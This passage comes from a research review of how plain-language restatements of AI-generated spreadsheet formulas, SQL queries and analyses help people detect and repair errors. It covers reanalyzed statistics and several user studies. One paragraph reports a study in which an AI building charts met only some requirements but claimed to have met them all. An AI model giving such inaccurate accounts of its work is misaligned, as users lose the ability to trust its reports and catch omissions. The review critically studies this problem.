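This treats the guidance group's counts as exact expected values, even though they come from only twelve people. Next steps contribute (19 − 7)² / 7 = 20.6 to the total. Reduced scope contributes (5 − 1)² / 1 = 16, almost a quarter of the total, because the guidance group did it only once. If they had done it twice, it would contribute 4.5. The formula also doesn't adjust for the different number of labels each group had in these categories, 332 in one and 370 in the other.

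An ordinary two-sample test allows for chance variation in both groups. It pools the counts to calculate how many of each label to expect in each group. The 26 next steps, for example, would be expected to split into about 12.3 and 13.7, so the observed 19 and 7 contribute 6.9 instead of 20.6. The total over all 14 categories is 29.4.

| Test on the published counts | χ² | Degrees of freedom | p |
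|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance group's counts taken as exact | 70.3 | 13 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Ordinary two-sample test | 29.4 | 13 | 0.006 |
| Two-sample test without self-written steps | 20.2 | 12 | 0.06 |

The first row also corrects the printed p-value, which should be a thousand times smaller for a statistic of 70.3. The ordinary test still finds a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance, though not nearly as unlikely as the article implies.

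The last row leaves out "self-breakdown", in which users wrote their own list of steps. The guidance group did this 13 times and the restatement group once. We can learn little from this about how people respond to restatements, because the guidance group's screen told them to write steps in empty boxes, while the restatement group's boxes were already filled in. That is a good reason to set this category aside, along with the two that Liu and colleagues excluded. Without it, the difference between the groups is no longer statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

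Even these revised tests overstate the evidence, because they treat every label as an independent observation. The full set of 734 labels comes from 293 requests by only 24 people. One request could receive several labels, and someone who likes to work in small steps will do so repeatedly. Two or three such people in the restatement group could have produced most of its eleven next steps in the house task. Researchers usually handle this by analyzing the data by person, but the published table has no breakdown by participant. A rough correction is to divide the statistic by a factor that reflects the clustering. If that factor were a modest 1.5 (an assumption, since the data needed to estimate it are missing), the statistic would fall from 29.4 to 19.6 and p would rise to about 0.11.

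The labels involve judgement. Two researchers first labelled the requests separately and agreed on 57.3% of the strategies, then discussed every disagreement until they settled on one answer. They had agreed on 98% of the ways the output had failed, so strategies were much harder to classify. The records they worked from included the restatements, so they could tell which group a request came from.

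The final problem, which a larger sample would not remove, is that the restatement group differed from the guidance group in several ways at once: it had an account of what the code did, ready-made text to edit, and no menus for the type of result. Editable text alone could reduce restarts, because changing one word and resubmitting the rest does not count as starting over, whether or not the restatement taught the user anything. To separate these influences, an experiment would need one group that could read the restatement but not edit it, and another with editable text that didn't describe the code.

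### Newer systems and later studies

A 2026 model would rarely drop one of three simple criteria. Partial answers now occur in larger jobs instead, such as file reviews that agents leave unfinished. Nobody seems to have repeated the Excel experiment with a current model, but several later studies are relevant to parts of it.

The nearest successor is *Dango* (2025), a system for cleaning and combining tables, which 38 people at Purdue University tested in three versions. In the first, a language model summarised the generated script in free text. The second instead used fixed rules to turn the script into editable steps, much like the Excel restatements. The third added clarifying questions. An "attempt" ended when a participant submitted a wrong script or started again from scratch, so counting attempts measures rework more closely than counting requests does.

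| | Summary | Editable steps | Steps and questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per task | 2.00 | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| Average time to fix a wrong first script | 4 min 6 s | 2 min 41 s | 2 min 25 s |

One participant complained that the summaries "didn't clearly distinguish between partially inaccurate and accurate responses", which made it slow to compare versions. This is the partial-answer problem again, and it suggests that the correct parts are easier to pick out from separate steps than from a paragraph. The evidence is better than in the Excel study because every participant tried all three versions, but it has some of the same weaknesses. Users could edit the steps but not the summary, so the difference in format may not be the only cause. The significance test for attempts (p = 0.03) covers all three versions together, so it doesn't establish that steps alone worked better than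 the summary. *Dango* also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now out of date.

Editable steps can also create rework. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) compared two interfaces with editable plans and assumptions against an ordinary chat assistant. The 18 participants all knew Python and could see the code. In the editable versions, changing an early step made the system regenerate everything after it, erasing any corrections the user had made there. One participant saw "no obvious way of going back without redoing all of the earlier changes", and some avoided editing early steps for this reason. Participants felt more in control with the editable versions, but they did not succeed more often, finish faster or need significantly fewer hints. In 31 of 108 task sessions, participants said they had finished while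 errors remained. Every task was built to make the AI fail, so the proportion would differ in ordinary work, but the result is still a reason not to rely on people's own judgement that a task is complete.

A design that leaves intermediate results in the sheet might protect finished work better. *Co-audit* (2023) describes ColDeco, a spreadsheet tool that lets users split a generated column into helper columns, each with a plain-language description. For a column of people's initials, one helper column joins the first and middle initials before the last initial is added, so a user can check that piece on its own. One participant in the Excel study did something similar by hand, creating temporary columns.

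Asking questions before the work begins can move users' effort earlier without reducing it. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, gave 24 people a spreadsheet agent with and without a planning stage. Planning cut the average number of later refinements from 2.2 to 1.4 but raised the total number of turns from 3.6 to 5.3. The workbooks were similar with and without planning.

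*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) is the most direct later test of whether people notice a partial answer. It showed marketing and sales staff plain-language accounts of data analyses and hid the code. The researchers had checked every account by hand, so untrue restatements were not a factor. One task asked how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tried only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed when the account was in ordinary paragraphs, and eight of nine noticed when it was in separate steps. Only four of nine noticed in a third version that listed alternatives beside each step, perhaps because the extra technical text distracted them. These groups are tiny, and the difference between five of ten and eight of nine could easily be chance (p is about 0.14). This was also the only flaw for which separate steps made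 a substantial difference.

For both the price range and the house criteria, the request spelled out what a complete answer had to cover, so a reader could compare "$800 to $1,200" with "$1,000" and see the gap. For other omissions, the request gave no such guide, and because a restatement lists only what the system did, readers had to work out for themselves what was missing. When the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, most of the marketing staff missed the omission, although they knew that holidays affect sales. Virk and Liu had warned the staff that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus for finding the most, yet the staff still flagged wrong steps more readily than absent ones.

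## Telling wrong answers from right ones

The Excel study did not test whether restatements help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Testing that requires an experiment in which people judge outputs that the researchers already know to be right or wrong. The newest such experiments, from 2026, concern data analysis and code. Three older ones, published between 2018 and 2021, used systems whose error rates are now out of date, but they still show how ordinary readers handle a mix of right and wrong answers.

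### Data claims and code

Law, Li and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that analyzes visits to an online shop, described in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*. In one example, it reports that 31.3% of South African mobile shoppers abandon their carts. Pointing at the figure opens a panel with the steps behind it: keep the visits on mobile devices, keep those from South Africa, work out how many reached each stage, then subtract the 36% who reached the checkout from the 67.3% who put something in the cart. The program fills the panel from a record of the operations it ran, so the panel is a grounded restatement with the results added.

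Law and colleagues then showed ten statements about the shop's data, four of them wrong, to 90 people whose jobs involve data analysis. One group of 30 saw only the statements, another also saw Python code with its output, and the third saw the statements with the panel of steps. Everyone rated each statement from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

| Average rating | Right statements | Wrong statements | Difference |
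|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 1.11 | 1.63 | −0.52 |
| Statement and code | 2.40 | 0.03 | 2.37 |
| Statement and steps | 2.79 | −2.17 | 4.96 |

People who saw only the statements rated the wrong ones slightly higher than the right ones, presumably because the wrong ones happened to sound more plausible. Seeing the steps seems to have greatly improved the panel group's judgement, but the interface also colored every wrong claim red for them, along with the part of the panel that conflicted with it, and never did this to a right claim. Participants could have scored well by looking at the colors and ignoring the steps. A real checking program would miss some errors and flag some right claims.

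The code group saw no such warnings, so its result is better evidence of what people can do with an unmarked account of the operations. They became much more doubtful about the wrong statements, but on average they still rated them neutral rather than rejecting them. Sixteen of the 30 had little or no coding experience, and a plain-language version might have helped them more. To test this, Law and colleagues would have needed a fourth group that saw the steps without the red marks.

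In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, all ten statements were right. The steps raised the average rating from 0.93 to 2.55, and code raised it almost as much, to 2.44. The higher ratings could reflect either better judgement or greater trust in anything that comes with an explanation.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested plain-language descriptions without any error warnings. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a result breaks a stated rule. The 86 participants, all Python programmers, each saw ten short functions they could assume were correct, each with an assertion written by a language model. They judged whether each assertion correctly described its function's behavior.

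Some assertions came with an English comment describing what the assertion checked. Such a comment is close to a restatement, but it describes a check on a result rather than the operations that produced it. The researchers made some comments match the assertion exactly and made others leave out a condition, add one, or do both.

Programmers recognized 74% of the right assertions as right but only 49% of the wrong ones as wrong, and they were about equally confident in both cases. One function listed the elements common to two lists, without repeats. The wrong assertion for it mishandled repeated elements, so for the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4 it required the result 1, 1 instead of the correct result, 1. For this function, 92% of participants recognized the right assertion and 10% recognized the wrong one.

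Even exact comments produced no significant improvement. Participants took about 20 seconds longer with an exact comment than with none (114.5 seconds against 94.3), so they apparently read it. When comments left out a condition, accuracy was 54.3%, compared with 62.7% without a comment, but confidence was higher (4.25 out of 5 against 3.99). Accuracy with these incomplete comments was significantly lower than with exact comments (p = 0.037), but not significantly lower than with no comment. Kaufman and colleagues did not correct for testing several outcomes, so the result needs to be replicated.

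The lack of benefit from exact comments may not apply to people who can't read code. These programmers could see the assertion and a description of what the function should do, so the comment added no information. A spreadsheet user who sees only a number gains much more from a sentence about where it came from.

Ten other programmers thought aloud while judging assertions. They tended to do well when they could compare an assertion with the function's description condition by condition. One noticed that "we are missing the requirement that they are all integers". They had more trouble spotting wrong assertions that they couldn't easily compare this way. In the main experiment, people who correctly rejected a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted it took 97.

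Two other recent studies have more encouraging results but don't measure error detection separately. *QueryGenie* (2025) describes a database assistant that displays its intermediate steps. Its users got 65 of 72 tasks right, compared with 48 of 72 for users of another assistant running on the same model, GPT-4o. They also took longer, at 203 seconds per task compared with 130, or 3 minutes 45 seconds per correct result compared with 3 minutes 15 seconds. The score counts final results, so it reflects repair as well as detection, and *QueryGenie* had several features that the other assistant lacked.

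*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent that explained each step with one that gave only a closing summary. The sixteen participants found slightly more problems when the agent explained each step (2.12 per session against 1.75), but this count doesn't include any correct steps they wrongly doubted.

### Choosing among table queries

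The oldest experiment best combines accurate restatements with a test of whether people can detect errors. Berant and colleagues recruited 35 crowd workers, who did not need technical knowledge, and gave each 20 questions about tables from Wikipedia. For every question, the workers saw seven candidate queries in random order, each with a sentence describing it and highlighting on the table cells it used. They had to choose the right query or answer "None".

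One question was how many more ships were wrecked in Lake Huron than in Lake Erie. The first candidate query calculated the difference between the number of rows for Huron and Erie. Another compared Huron with Lake Superior, and a third counted only the Huron wrecks with the most lives lost. Rules generated the sentences describing these queries from the queries themselves, so they are full restatements, although the workers saw them before choosing which query to run.

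Workers answered 78.4% of their 20 questions correctly. When non-experts saw only the formal queries, without sentences or highlighting, they could not identify the correct ones.

In 392 of the 700 trials, at least one of the seven queries was right, and workers chose a right one 312 times (80%). In the other 308, every query was wrong, and the overall success rate implies that workers said so about 237 times (77%). They were therefore almost as good at recognizing when every query was wrong as at choosing a right one, unlike the programmers who judged assertions.

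Showing seven sentences side by side probably helped, because it draws attention to the words that differ, such as "Erie" and "Superior". Someone who receives a single answer can compare it only with the question. Also, no group judged the answers without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations added to what people could have worked out from the table.

The system alone ranked a right query first in 37.1% of trials, though this figure isn't evidence of how current models would perform. Workers' choices raised the share to 44.6%. Berant and colleagues also report a "hybrid" score of 48.7%, which counts the system's first choice whenever a worker rejected all seven queries. This recovered 29 right queries that workers had wrongly rejected, but it would also have returned a wrong query in about 237 trials where workers had correctly rejected all seven.

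A separate comparison of 20 workers measured the effect of adding highlighting to the sentences. The two groups were equally accurate, but workers with highlighting averaged 16.2 minutes for 20 questions, compared with 24.7 minutes for those with sentences only. The medians were closer (16.6 and 20.7 minutes), so a few slow readers account for part of the difference.

Highlighting used one style for the cells that supplied the answer, another for cells the query had examined and a third for the rest of the relevant columns. Workers could dismiss some candidates at a glance because the wrong cells were highlighted. But two different queries can produce the same highlighting. In a table of soccer players, "more than 4" games and "at least 5 and also less than 17" selected identical rows, so workers could distinguish the queries only by reading the sentences describing them.

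### Answers drawn from text

There is more evidence from question-answering systems that search encyclopedia articles, though their explanations are less like restatements. Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) proposed in *QED* that an answer be explained by marking the sentence that contains it and matching phrases in that sentence with phrases in the question. Asked who wrote the film *Howl's Moving Castle*, a system might answer Hayao Miyazaki. The explanation would mark the sentence stating that he wrote and directed it, and link the film's title there to the title in the question. The answer then follows from the simple inference that if the film was "written and directed by" someone, that person wrote it.

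The researchers tested this on 354 people, using 50 right and 50 wrong answers from a real system. They made the explanations by hand to imitate an ideal system that reasoned this way. They told raters that the system had used the highlighted information, but the model behind the answers had not produced the explanations. The explanations set out steps, as restatements do, but they aren't based on what the model did.

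In the table below, d′ is the sensitivity measure from signal detection theory, calculated from the average accuracies. The 44.6% is also calculated, from the group's overall accuracy of 67.5%.

| What raters saw | Accuracy on right answers | Accuracy on wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage with answer marked | 90.4% | 44.6% | 1.17 |
| Answer sentence also marked | 92.4% | 47.1% | 1.36 |
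| Matched phrases also marked | 90.6% | 49.7% | 1.31 |

The full explanation helped people catch about five more wrong answers in every hundred, an effect unlikely to be due to chance. But marking the sentence alone improved people's ability to tell wrong answers from right ones at least as much. The matched phrases mostly made people readier to reject answers, including right ones. Even with explanations designed to be ideal, people accepted half of the wrong answers. Lamm and colleagues had told the raters that the system was wrong about half the time, but the raters still accepted roughly 71% of its answers.

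González, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?*, found larger benefits from simpler explanations. Their system supported its answer with a sentence or paragraph from Wikipedia, spoken or shown on a screen. These extracts are evidence for the answer and don't describe what the system did, so of the three, they are the least like a restatement. Seven groups of 75 people each judged 40 answers, half of which were right. They earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one.

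| What users received | Accuracy, spoken | Accuracy, on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.2% | Not tested |
| Answer and confidence score | 68.1% | Not tested |
| Also a sentence of evidence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Also a condensed summary of the evidence | 71.3% | Not tested |
| Also a paragraph of evidence | 70.4% | 77.6% |

The same paragraph worked better on the screen than aloud. It took 30 to 40 seconds to hear, and listeners couldn't skip back to a phrase as readers can. The condensed summary, which the researchers wrote themselves, was no longer than the sentence but contained more facts, and it helped listeners less. A voice assistant that read out six steps of a query would probably have the same problem.

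Hearing a sentence instead of only a confidence score reduced the share of wrong answers people accepted from 40% to 34%. The overall accuracies imply that the share of right answers they accepted rose from about 76% to 85%, so more of the gain came from accepting right answers than from rejecting wrong ones. On a screen, people accepted 32% of wrong answers with a sentence and 30% with a paragraph. These two figures have no proper baseline, because nobody tested the answer and confidence score alone on a screen.

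González and colleagues also removed questions where the system was right but the extract didn't support its answer. In everyday use, some right answers come with poor evidence, and people might reject them. Still, supporting text clearly helped people decide what to believe, and the improvement was greater than in the QED study. This may be partly because the QED raters had the passage even without an explanation, while listeners who heard only an answer had nothing to check it against.

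### Errors in the words and errors behind them

A restatement can expose a mistake in the operations, but many wrong answers come from correct operations on bad data. The invented table below illustrates the difference, using the example of a shop manager who asks how much buyers from Leeds spent in March, excluding refunded orders.

| Order | Month | Buyer city | Shop city | Amount | Refunded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
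| 101 | March | Leeds | York | £40 | No |
| 102 | March | Leeds | Leeds | £60 | Yes |
| 103 | March | York | Leeds | £50 | No |
| 104 | April | Leeds | Leeds | £30 | No |

Only order 101 qualifies, so the answer is £40. The correct restatement is "select rows where Month is March, Buyer city is Leeds and Refunded is No; sum Amount". Six kinds of error could lead to a wrong answer.

| Error | What the restatement would contain | Result | True figure |
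|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong column | "Shop city is Leeds" | £50 | £40 |
| Wrong filter | "Month is April" | £30 | £40 |
| Missing step | No mention of refunds | £100 | £40 |
| Duplicate row: order 101 appears twice | The correct text | £80 | £40 |
| Outdated source: the file lacks a new £25 order | The correct text | £40 | £65 |
| Invented value: the receipt for order 101 says £70 | The correct text | £40 | £70 |

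When the error is a wrong column or filter, the text meets the first two of the five conditions for a benefit, because it is true and covers the faulty step. The other three depend on the manager, who must read it, know that the buyer's city is the one that matters and have a way to make the correction. People can still miss an error that the text shows them. When Virk and Liu asked business staff to review an AI's plan for maximizing sales, none of the first ten questioned why it considered only values within the range of past data, a limit that has a statistical justification. In the question-answering experiment with spoken and visual evidence, many people accepted that baseball's National League has 30 teams, although the extract gave 30 as the total for two leagues "with 15 teams in each".

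When a step is missing, readers can't spot the error from the wording alone. The manager has to remember the rule about refunds and notice that no step applies it, so the fourth condition, knowing what the system should have done, matters most. One of the wrong statements in the online shop experiment put email's share of traffic among people aged 45 to 70 at 45%, but the analysis had never filtered by age, so the figure was for all ages. A reader can find the missing step by comparing each part of the claim with the steps, much as the programmers compared conditions.

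That comparison fails if the account is untrue. *Vibe Coding for Visualization Implementation* (2026), a study of people who make charts by instructing an AI, found that when a request contained several requirements, the AI often met only some of them but reported that it had met them all. Such a summary breaks the first condition and hides the omissions that the reader needs to find.

The second condition fails for the last three errors in the table because the fault isn't in any step the restatement describes. The manager could understand the restatement perfectly and still approve the wrong figure. Berant and colleagues' workers judged whether a query suited a question, with the data table taken as correct, so their success rate applies only to errors in the operations. If a quarter of wrong answers came from faulty data and readers caught none of those, a detection rate of 77% would fall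 to 58%.

Some duplicates come from the analysis itself. If an order arrives in two deliveries, joining the table of orders to the table of deliveries produces two rows for that order, and a sum then counts its price twice. *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* (2026) warns that hiding such joins behind what looks like a single table can cause errors in totals. A restatement that included "join Orders to Deliveries" would give an expert a clue, but most managers would not know that joining can multiply rows. A row count after each step would help more, because "2 rows selected" is suspicious if only one order qualifies. Law and colleagues' system records such counts with its filters.

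To spot an outdated file, a manager needs different information, such as the source's name and the date of its latest entry. The fifth condition also applies, because the manager can't fix the problem by editing the steps and needs access to a newer file. *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization* (2026) deals with similar faults in charts. The researchers planted five kinds of problem in a dataset, including missing values, inconsistent dates and corrupted ZIP codes. They argue that an AI should state its assumptions about the data, since a script can run successfully and still produce a misleading chart.

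An invented value can stay hidden if it was in the table before the AI began answering the question. If another program guessed the amount of order 101 last month, today's restatement wouldn't be expected to mention it. But if the AI itself filled in the blank cell while answering the manager's question, a complete restatement would include "fill missing Amount for order 101 with an estimate", and the manager could ask for the receipt.

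## Repairing an error through the restatement

Users who spot a wrong step can reword the whole request, but the system may not fix that step, or may change other parts of the program. With an editable restatement, they can instead correct the sentence that describes the faulty step, and the system rewrites only that part of the program. Most experiments on this kind of repair use SQL database queries. Two found large gains and another found none, partly because the researchers compared the restatement with very different alternatives.

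### Changing one step

Tian and colleagues illustrate repair in SQLucid with an imaginary social scientist, Alice. She asks which airport had the most flights to the most popular destination in the first quarter of 2022. The system writes one query to find the destination and another to find the airport. Alice reads the steps of the destination query and sees that the system has wrongly taken "first quarter" to mean January and ignored the year. She corrects one step and adds another.

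| Steps before the repair | Steps after the repair |
|---|---|
| Merge the tables "flight" and "travel" | Unchanged |
| Keep records where month is January | Keep records where month is between January and March |
| (No step) | Keep only records from 2022 |
| Group the records by destination | Unchanged |
| Pick the group with the most records | Unchanged |
| Return the destination | Unchanged |

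Alice presses a button and receives a new airport name with a new restatement. She doesn't have to rebuild the merging, grouping or sorting, which were right the first time.

SQLucid uses a method that Tian and colleagues developed for STEPS. A program compares the old and new sentences piece by piece. If the user has only swapped one value, column or table for another, such as "January" for "February", the program makes the same swap in the SQL. Alice's edit turns a single month into a range, so it probably needs the system's other method, a language model trained to translate one sentence into one clause of a query. In tests, this model produced exactly the right clause 90.6% of the time. A set of rules then fits the new clause into the old query, such as by joining a table that the clause uses but the old query didn't.

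With the Excel add-in's method, Codex wrote the whole program again. Rewriting a single clause can still go wrong, but it leaves fewer chances to break parts that already worked.

Alice's repair may be incomplete, although Tian and colleagues don't mention this. The airport query has no date filter, so it counts flights to the chosen destination over the whole period the database covers. Suppose one airport sent 900 flights there in all but only 50 in the first quarter of 2022, while another sent 600, with 80 in that quarter. The repaired query would return the first airport. That answer would still be wrong if Alice wanted the busiest airport in that quarter, which is a natural reading of her question. In the example, she rereads the steps and is convinced that the result is correct. She found the date error where the restatement mentioned a date, but nothing in the airport query prompted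 her to look for a date error there.

### Editable steps compared with other tools

To test SQLucid, Tian and colleagues recruited 30 university students, half of whom had never used SQL. Participants had ten minutes with each of three tools to attempt eight database questions. The other two tools were versions of older designs, DIY and MISP. DIY also explains a query in steps, but users correct it by choosing replacements from drop-down menus. MISP gives users multiple-choice questions when its model is uncertain. All three tools used the same model to write queries. The last row of the table is calculated from the published results for each level of expertise.

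| | MISP | DIY | SQLucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed (of 8) | 3.0 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Completed tasks that were correct | 56% | 67% | 85% |
| Correct tasks (of 8) | 1.6 | 3.5 | 5.6 |

With SQLucid, people who had never used SQL got 5.4 tasks right on average, almost as many as the 5.9 for experts.

These scores combine detection with repair, because the first query was already right in about half the tasks and the user only had to accept it. By a rough calculation, the 85% figure implies that participants repaired about 70% of the wrong queries they worked through, assuming they never spoiled a right one. The same calculation for DIY gives between a quarter and a third. When SQLucid's first query was wrong, participants needed an average of 1.8 edits to fix it.

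Eight other people tried SQLucid with some of its features removed. With the text of the steps alone, 81.6% of their completed tasks were correct, compared with 84.3% with the full system, which also highlights the relevant data and shows intermediate results. That difference is too small to mean much with eight people. The extra features seem to have mattered more for speed, since participants completed 6.4 tasks with them and 4.9 without. Every version kept the editable steps, so this experiment can't show how much the restatement itself contributed.

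An earlier experiment with STEPS produced almost the same figures. Tian and colleagues gave 24 people the same kind of tasks, and 86% of the tasks they completed with STEPS were correct, compared with 68% for DIY and 57% for MISP. This agreement is weak evidence that another group would get the same result, because many of the same researchers ran both studies, using the same benchmark and their own rebuilt versions of the competing tools.

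The STEPS team also simulated a user who makes no mistakes, to estimate the most each tool could achieve. A script compared every query with the known answer, found all the errors and supplied a correct sentence for each faulty step. The query-writing model alone was right 57.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 97.9% with STEPS but only to 64.7% with DIY, because DIY's menu of replacements can't add a missing condition or restructure a query. Both tools explain the query in steps, so much of STEPS's advantage comes from letting users write any correction.

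### An experiment that found no gain

Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, compared DIY and MISP with SQLVis, which draws a query as a diagram, and with a more demanding alternative, editing the SQL by hand. The 26 participants worked for 45 minutes on queries that were all wrong, and a web application randomly assigned each query and tool.

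| Way of repairing | Queries repaired | Average time | Average time, easy queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the SQL | 55% | 110 s | 32 s |
| DIY: explained steps and menus | 56% | 111 s | 56 s |
| SQLVis: diagram | 60% | 116 s | 79 s |
| MISP: clarifying questions | 53% | 129 s | 96 s |

The differences in accuracy (p = 0.82) and overall time (p = 0.52) could easily be due to chance. Times differed significantly only for easy queries, where direct editing was fastest. One participant called stepping through a query "very redundant and time-consuming" because most errors were obvious at first glance.

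Participants nevertheless liked the explained steps. Thirteen of the 26 ranked DIY the most useful option and nobody ranked it last, while seven put direct editing first. Most thought DIY helped them find errors, but half said it didn't help them fix those errors. The menus could only replace one item with another, so for anything else people had to edit the SQL themselves. DIY also gave them little help checking their edits.

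This complaint is consistent with the simulation and partly explains the conflict with the SQLucid result. SQLucid users could rewrite, add or delete any step, while DIY users saw a mistake described in English but had to fix it in SQL or through a menu that might not contain the answer.

The studies also differed in how else participants could fix errors. In Ning and colleagues' study, participants could always edit the SQL, and 17 of the 26 knew at least the basics of the language. In the STEPS study, they could look at the SQL but not change it. An aid helps much less when someone already has a good way to make the repair. Neither SQLucid nor STEPS was compared with a version that lacked the restatement, so their results show that editable steps worked better than menus and clarifying questions, but they don't isolate the effect of the restatement.

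Ning and colleagues showed participants only wrong queries, so nobody could score by recognising a correct one. Someone who judges queries well but fixes them poorly would do reasonably well in the SQLucid study and badly in theirs. Ning and colleagues' participants also knew they were looking for errors, so a restatement that raised suspicion would have helped them less.

A more serious problem with the analysis is that Ning and colleagues counted a task as direct editing if the participant ignored the assigned aid and edited the SQL by hand. Participants used DIY and SQLVis each in about 74% of the tasks that offered them, and MISP in 41%. If the web application assigned each option equally often, slightly more tasks moved into the direct-editing group than started there.

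The participants' own behaviour partly decided which group a task fell into, so the groups may be less comparable than under random assignment. An expert who noticed an obvious mistake and corrected it in 20 seconds would have added a quick success to the direct-editing group, leaving DIY with the harder cases. Experts did ignore DIY more often than others, using it in 53% of the tasks that offered it, compared with 86% for novices. This could make direct editing look better than it was, particularly for easy queries, or worse if people ignored the aids on queries that baffled them.

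The study was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Participants attempted about 570 queries, roughly 143 for each option. At that size, the difference between any two options is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way, and by more if the same people tend to succeed repeatedly. So even with results of 55% and 56%, the explained steps could have provided a useful benefit or done some harm.

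Editable steps probably help people who can't write SQL, if they can change the steps freely. There is little reason to expect the same benefit for someone who can fix the query directly. DIY's results show that a good description of an error isn't enough if the user has no adequate way to act on it.

### Describing the fault instead of editing it

Users can also read a restatement and tell the system what it got wrong. Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah (2020), in *Speak to your Parser*, collected thousands of such corrections for a dataset called SPLASH. Ten workers who knew no SQL saw a question, a restatement of the query a model had written for it, and a few rows from each table. They decided whether the query was right and, if it wasn't, wrote a correction of at most about 15 words.

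One question asked for all locations whose names contain the word "film". The query found the right rows but returned their addresses. A worker identified both the error and the fix by writing, "Address is wrong. I want the name of the locations". Another question asked for the names of races held between 2009 and 2011, but the query looked for racing circuits whose latitude was between 2009 and 2011. The worker's correction was to use the table of races, which was right but incomplete because the query also needed a different column for the years.

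Elgohary and colleagues examined 200 corrections and judged that 81.5% fully described how to fix the query. Another 13.5% described part of the fix, and 5% only reworded the question. Most of the incomplete corrections were for queries with several errors.

The workers were also very good at telling right queries from wrong ones. They accepted 96.4% of the 427 right queries, and the published figures imply that they wrongly accepted only about 13 of some 4,700 wrong ones. Ordinary users would probably do much worse. The workers spent an average of six minutes on each item, and they had reason to expect mistakes because about 87% of the queries were wrong. Elgohary and colleagues also checked samples of the work, dismissed those who gave inaccurate answers and had others redo their items. Still, people who couldn't read the queries could judge and correct them from a restatement when they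 took the time.

The best model in 2020 applied only 25.1% of the corrections. Current models are far better at following an instruction like "return the name instead of the address", and someone in Alice's position could now type "use January to March 2022" as a follow-up message. None of these SQL experiments compared editing a step with telling a capable current model what to change, so they don't show that editing works better than an ordinary conversation.

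Users have difficulty describing an error they can't locate. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026), a study of people programming with AI help, found that any error largely halted the progress of near-novices. They struggled to identify the problem and put it into words, and sent the model messages such as "It's not displaying". The SPLASH workers had sentences that named the columns and operations, which gave them something specific to object to. This may be a benefit of restatements, but the comparison can't prove it because the two groups did such different tasks.

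The same study found that participants had to check the result after describing a change in words, because they couldn't be sure how much the model had altered. One described the burden of having to "go back and confirm" that it had done what they expected. Participants could see the program, its output and its settings, but still easily missed small mismatches between the request and the result. Ning and colleagues recorded a similar problem with MISP. When a participant asked it to change the column that a query returned, it also changed a column used to join two tables.

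Users must still check the result after editing a restatement, because the system has to translate the new sentence into code. But the edit shows them which part was supposed to change. *NaturalEdit* (2025) extends the idea to ordinary software by letting developers modify code through a plain-language version of it. All 20 participants in its test used AI programming tools frequently or almost always. Developers can also read the code itself, unlike Alice, who has only the restatement and the data.

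### What a user has to know

To repair the date filter, Alice had to know that the first quarter runs from January to March. Most people would know that, but other repairs depend on details of the data that even an expert may not know.

In a further test of SQLucid, its lead developer used the system to answer 100 database questions and got 89 right. Five of the failures came from his own misunderstandings. For a question about French citizens, his query looked for rows where citizenship was "French", but the database recorded it as "France". The restatement would have described his query correctly, so to see the mistake he needed to know which values the column contained. Tian and colleagues suggest that the system could flag values that don't match anything in the database.

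STEPS users had difficulty when several tables had a column with the same name. If a database has a "name" column for both students and teachers, the instruction "return the name" does not specify which column the system should use. The user has to look at the structure of the database to realise that the instruction is ambiguous.

Two experiments with a simulated household robot tested what information people need to suggest a fix. In both, the robot got stuck while trying to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Some explanations named only the action that failed, while others also described the circumstances that caused the failure.

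| Explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object |
| Failed action and context | The robot could not find the object because the object is hidden from view |

A restatement of operations would contain the failed action but not the context. The context shows why the action failed and how it might be fixed, for example by moving whatever blocks the view.

In *Explainable AI for System Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020) showed each of 45 people twelve failures. Participants who were given the context of a failure chose the right solution significantly more often than those who were told only which action had failed. The researchers also report that naming the action was better than giving no explanation, although participants didn't find it significantly easier to choose a solution.

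Their follow-up gave weaker support for naming the failed action alone. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021), 70 people diagnosed six failures without help and then twelve more with or without an explanation, and the researchers measured how much each person improved. People's proposed solutions improved more with explanations that included context than with no explanation (p = 0.007), but the researchers reported no significant gain from explanations that named only the failed action. Mentioning the last successful action also seemed to help (p = 0.006 against no explanation), though half of the people who were told this were also given the context.

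The studies disagree about whether naming the failed action helps people find a remedy, but both support adding the cause. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand and knew the true cause of every failure, which a real system often wouldn't. In the citizenship example, naming the action would mean saying "keep rows where citizenship is French; 0 rows found". Adding "the column contains France, Germany and Spain" would let almost anyone fix the error.

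### Adjusting a step or rewording the request

The size of the repair seems to influence whether users adjust a step or rewrite their request when they can do both. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied this in *XNLI* with a system that draws charts from typed requests. The system shows the data columns, filters and chart settings it used, and users can change them with on-screen controls.

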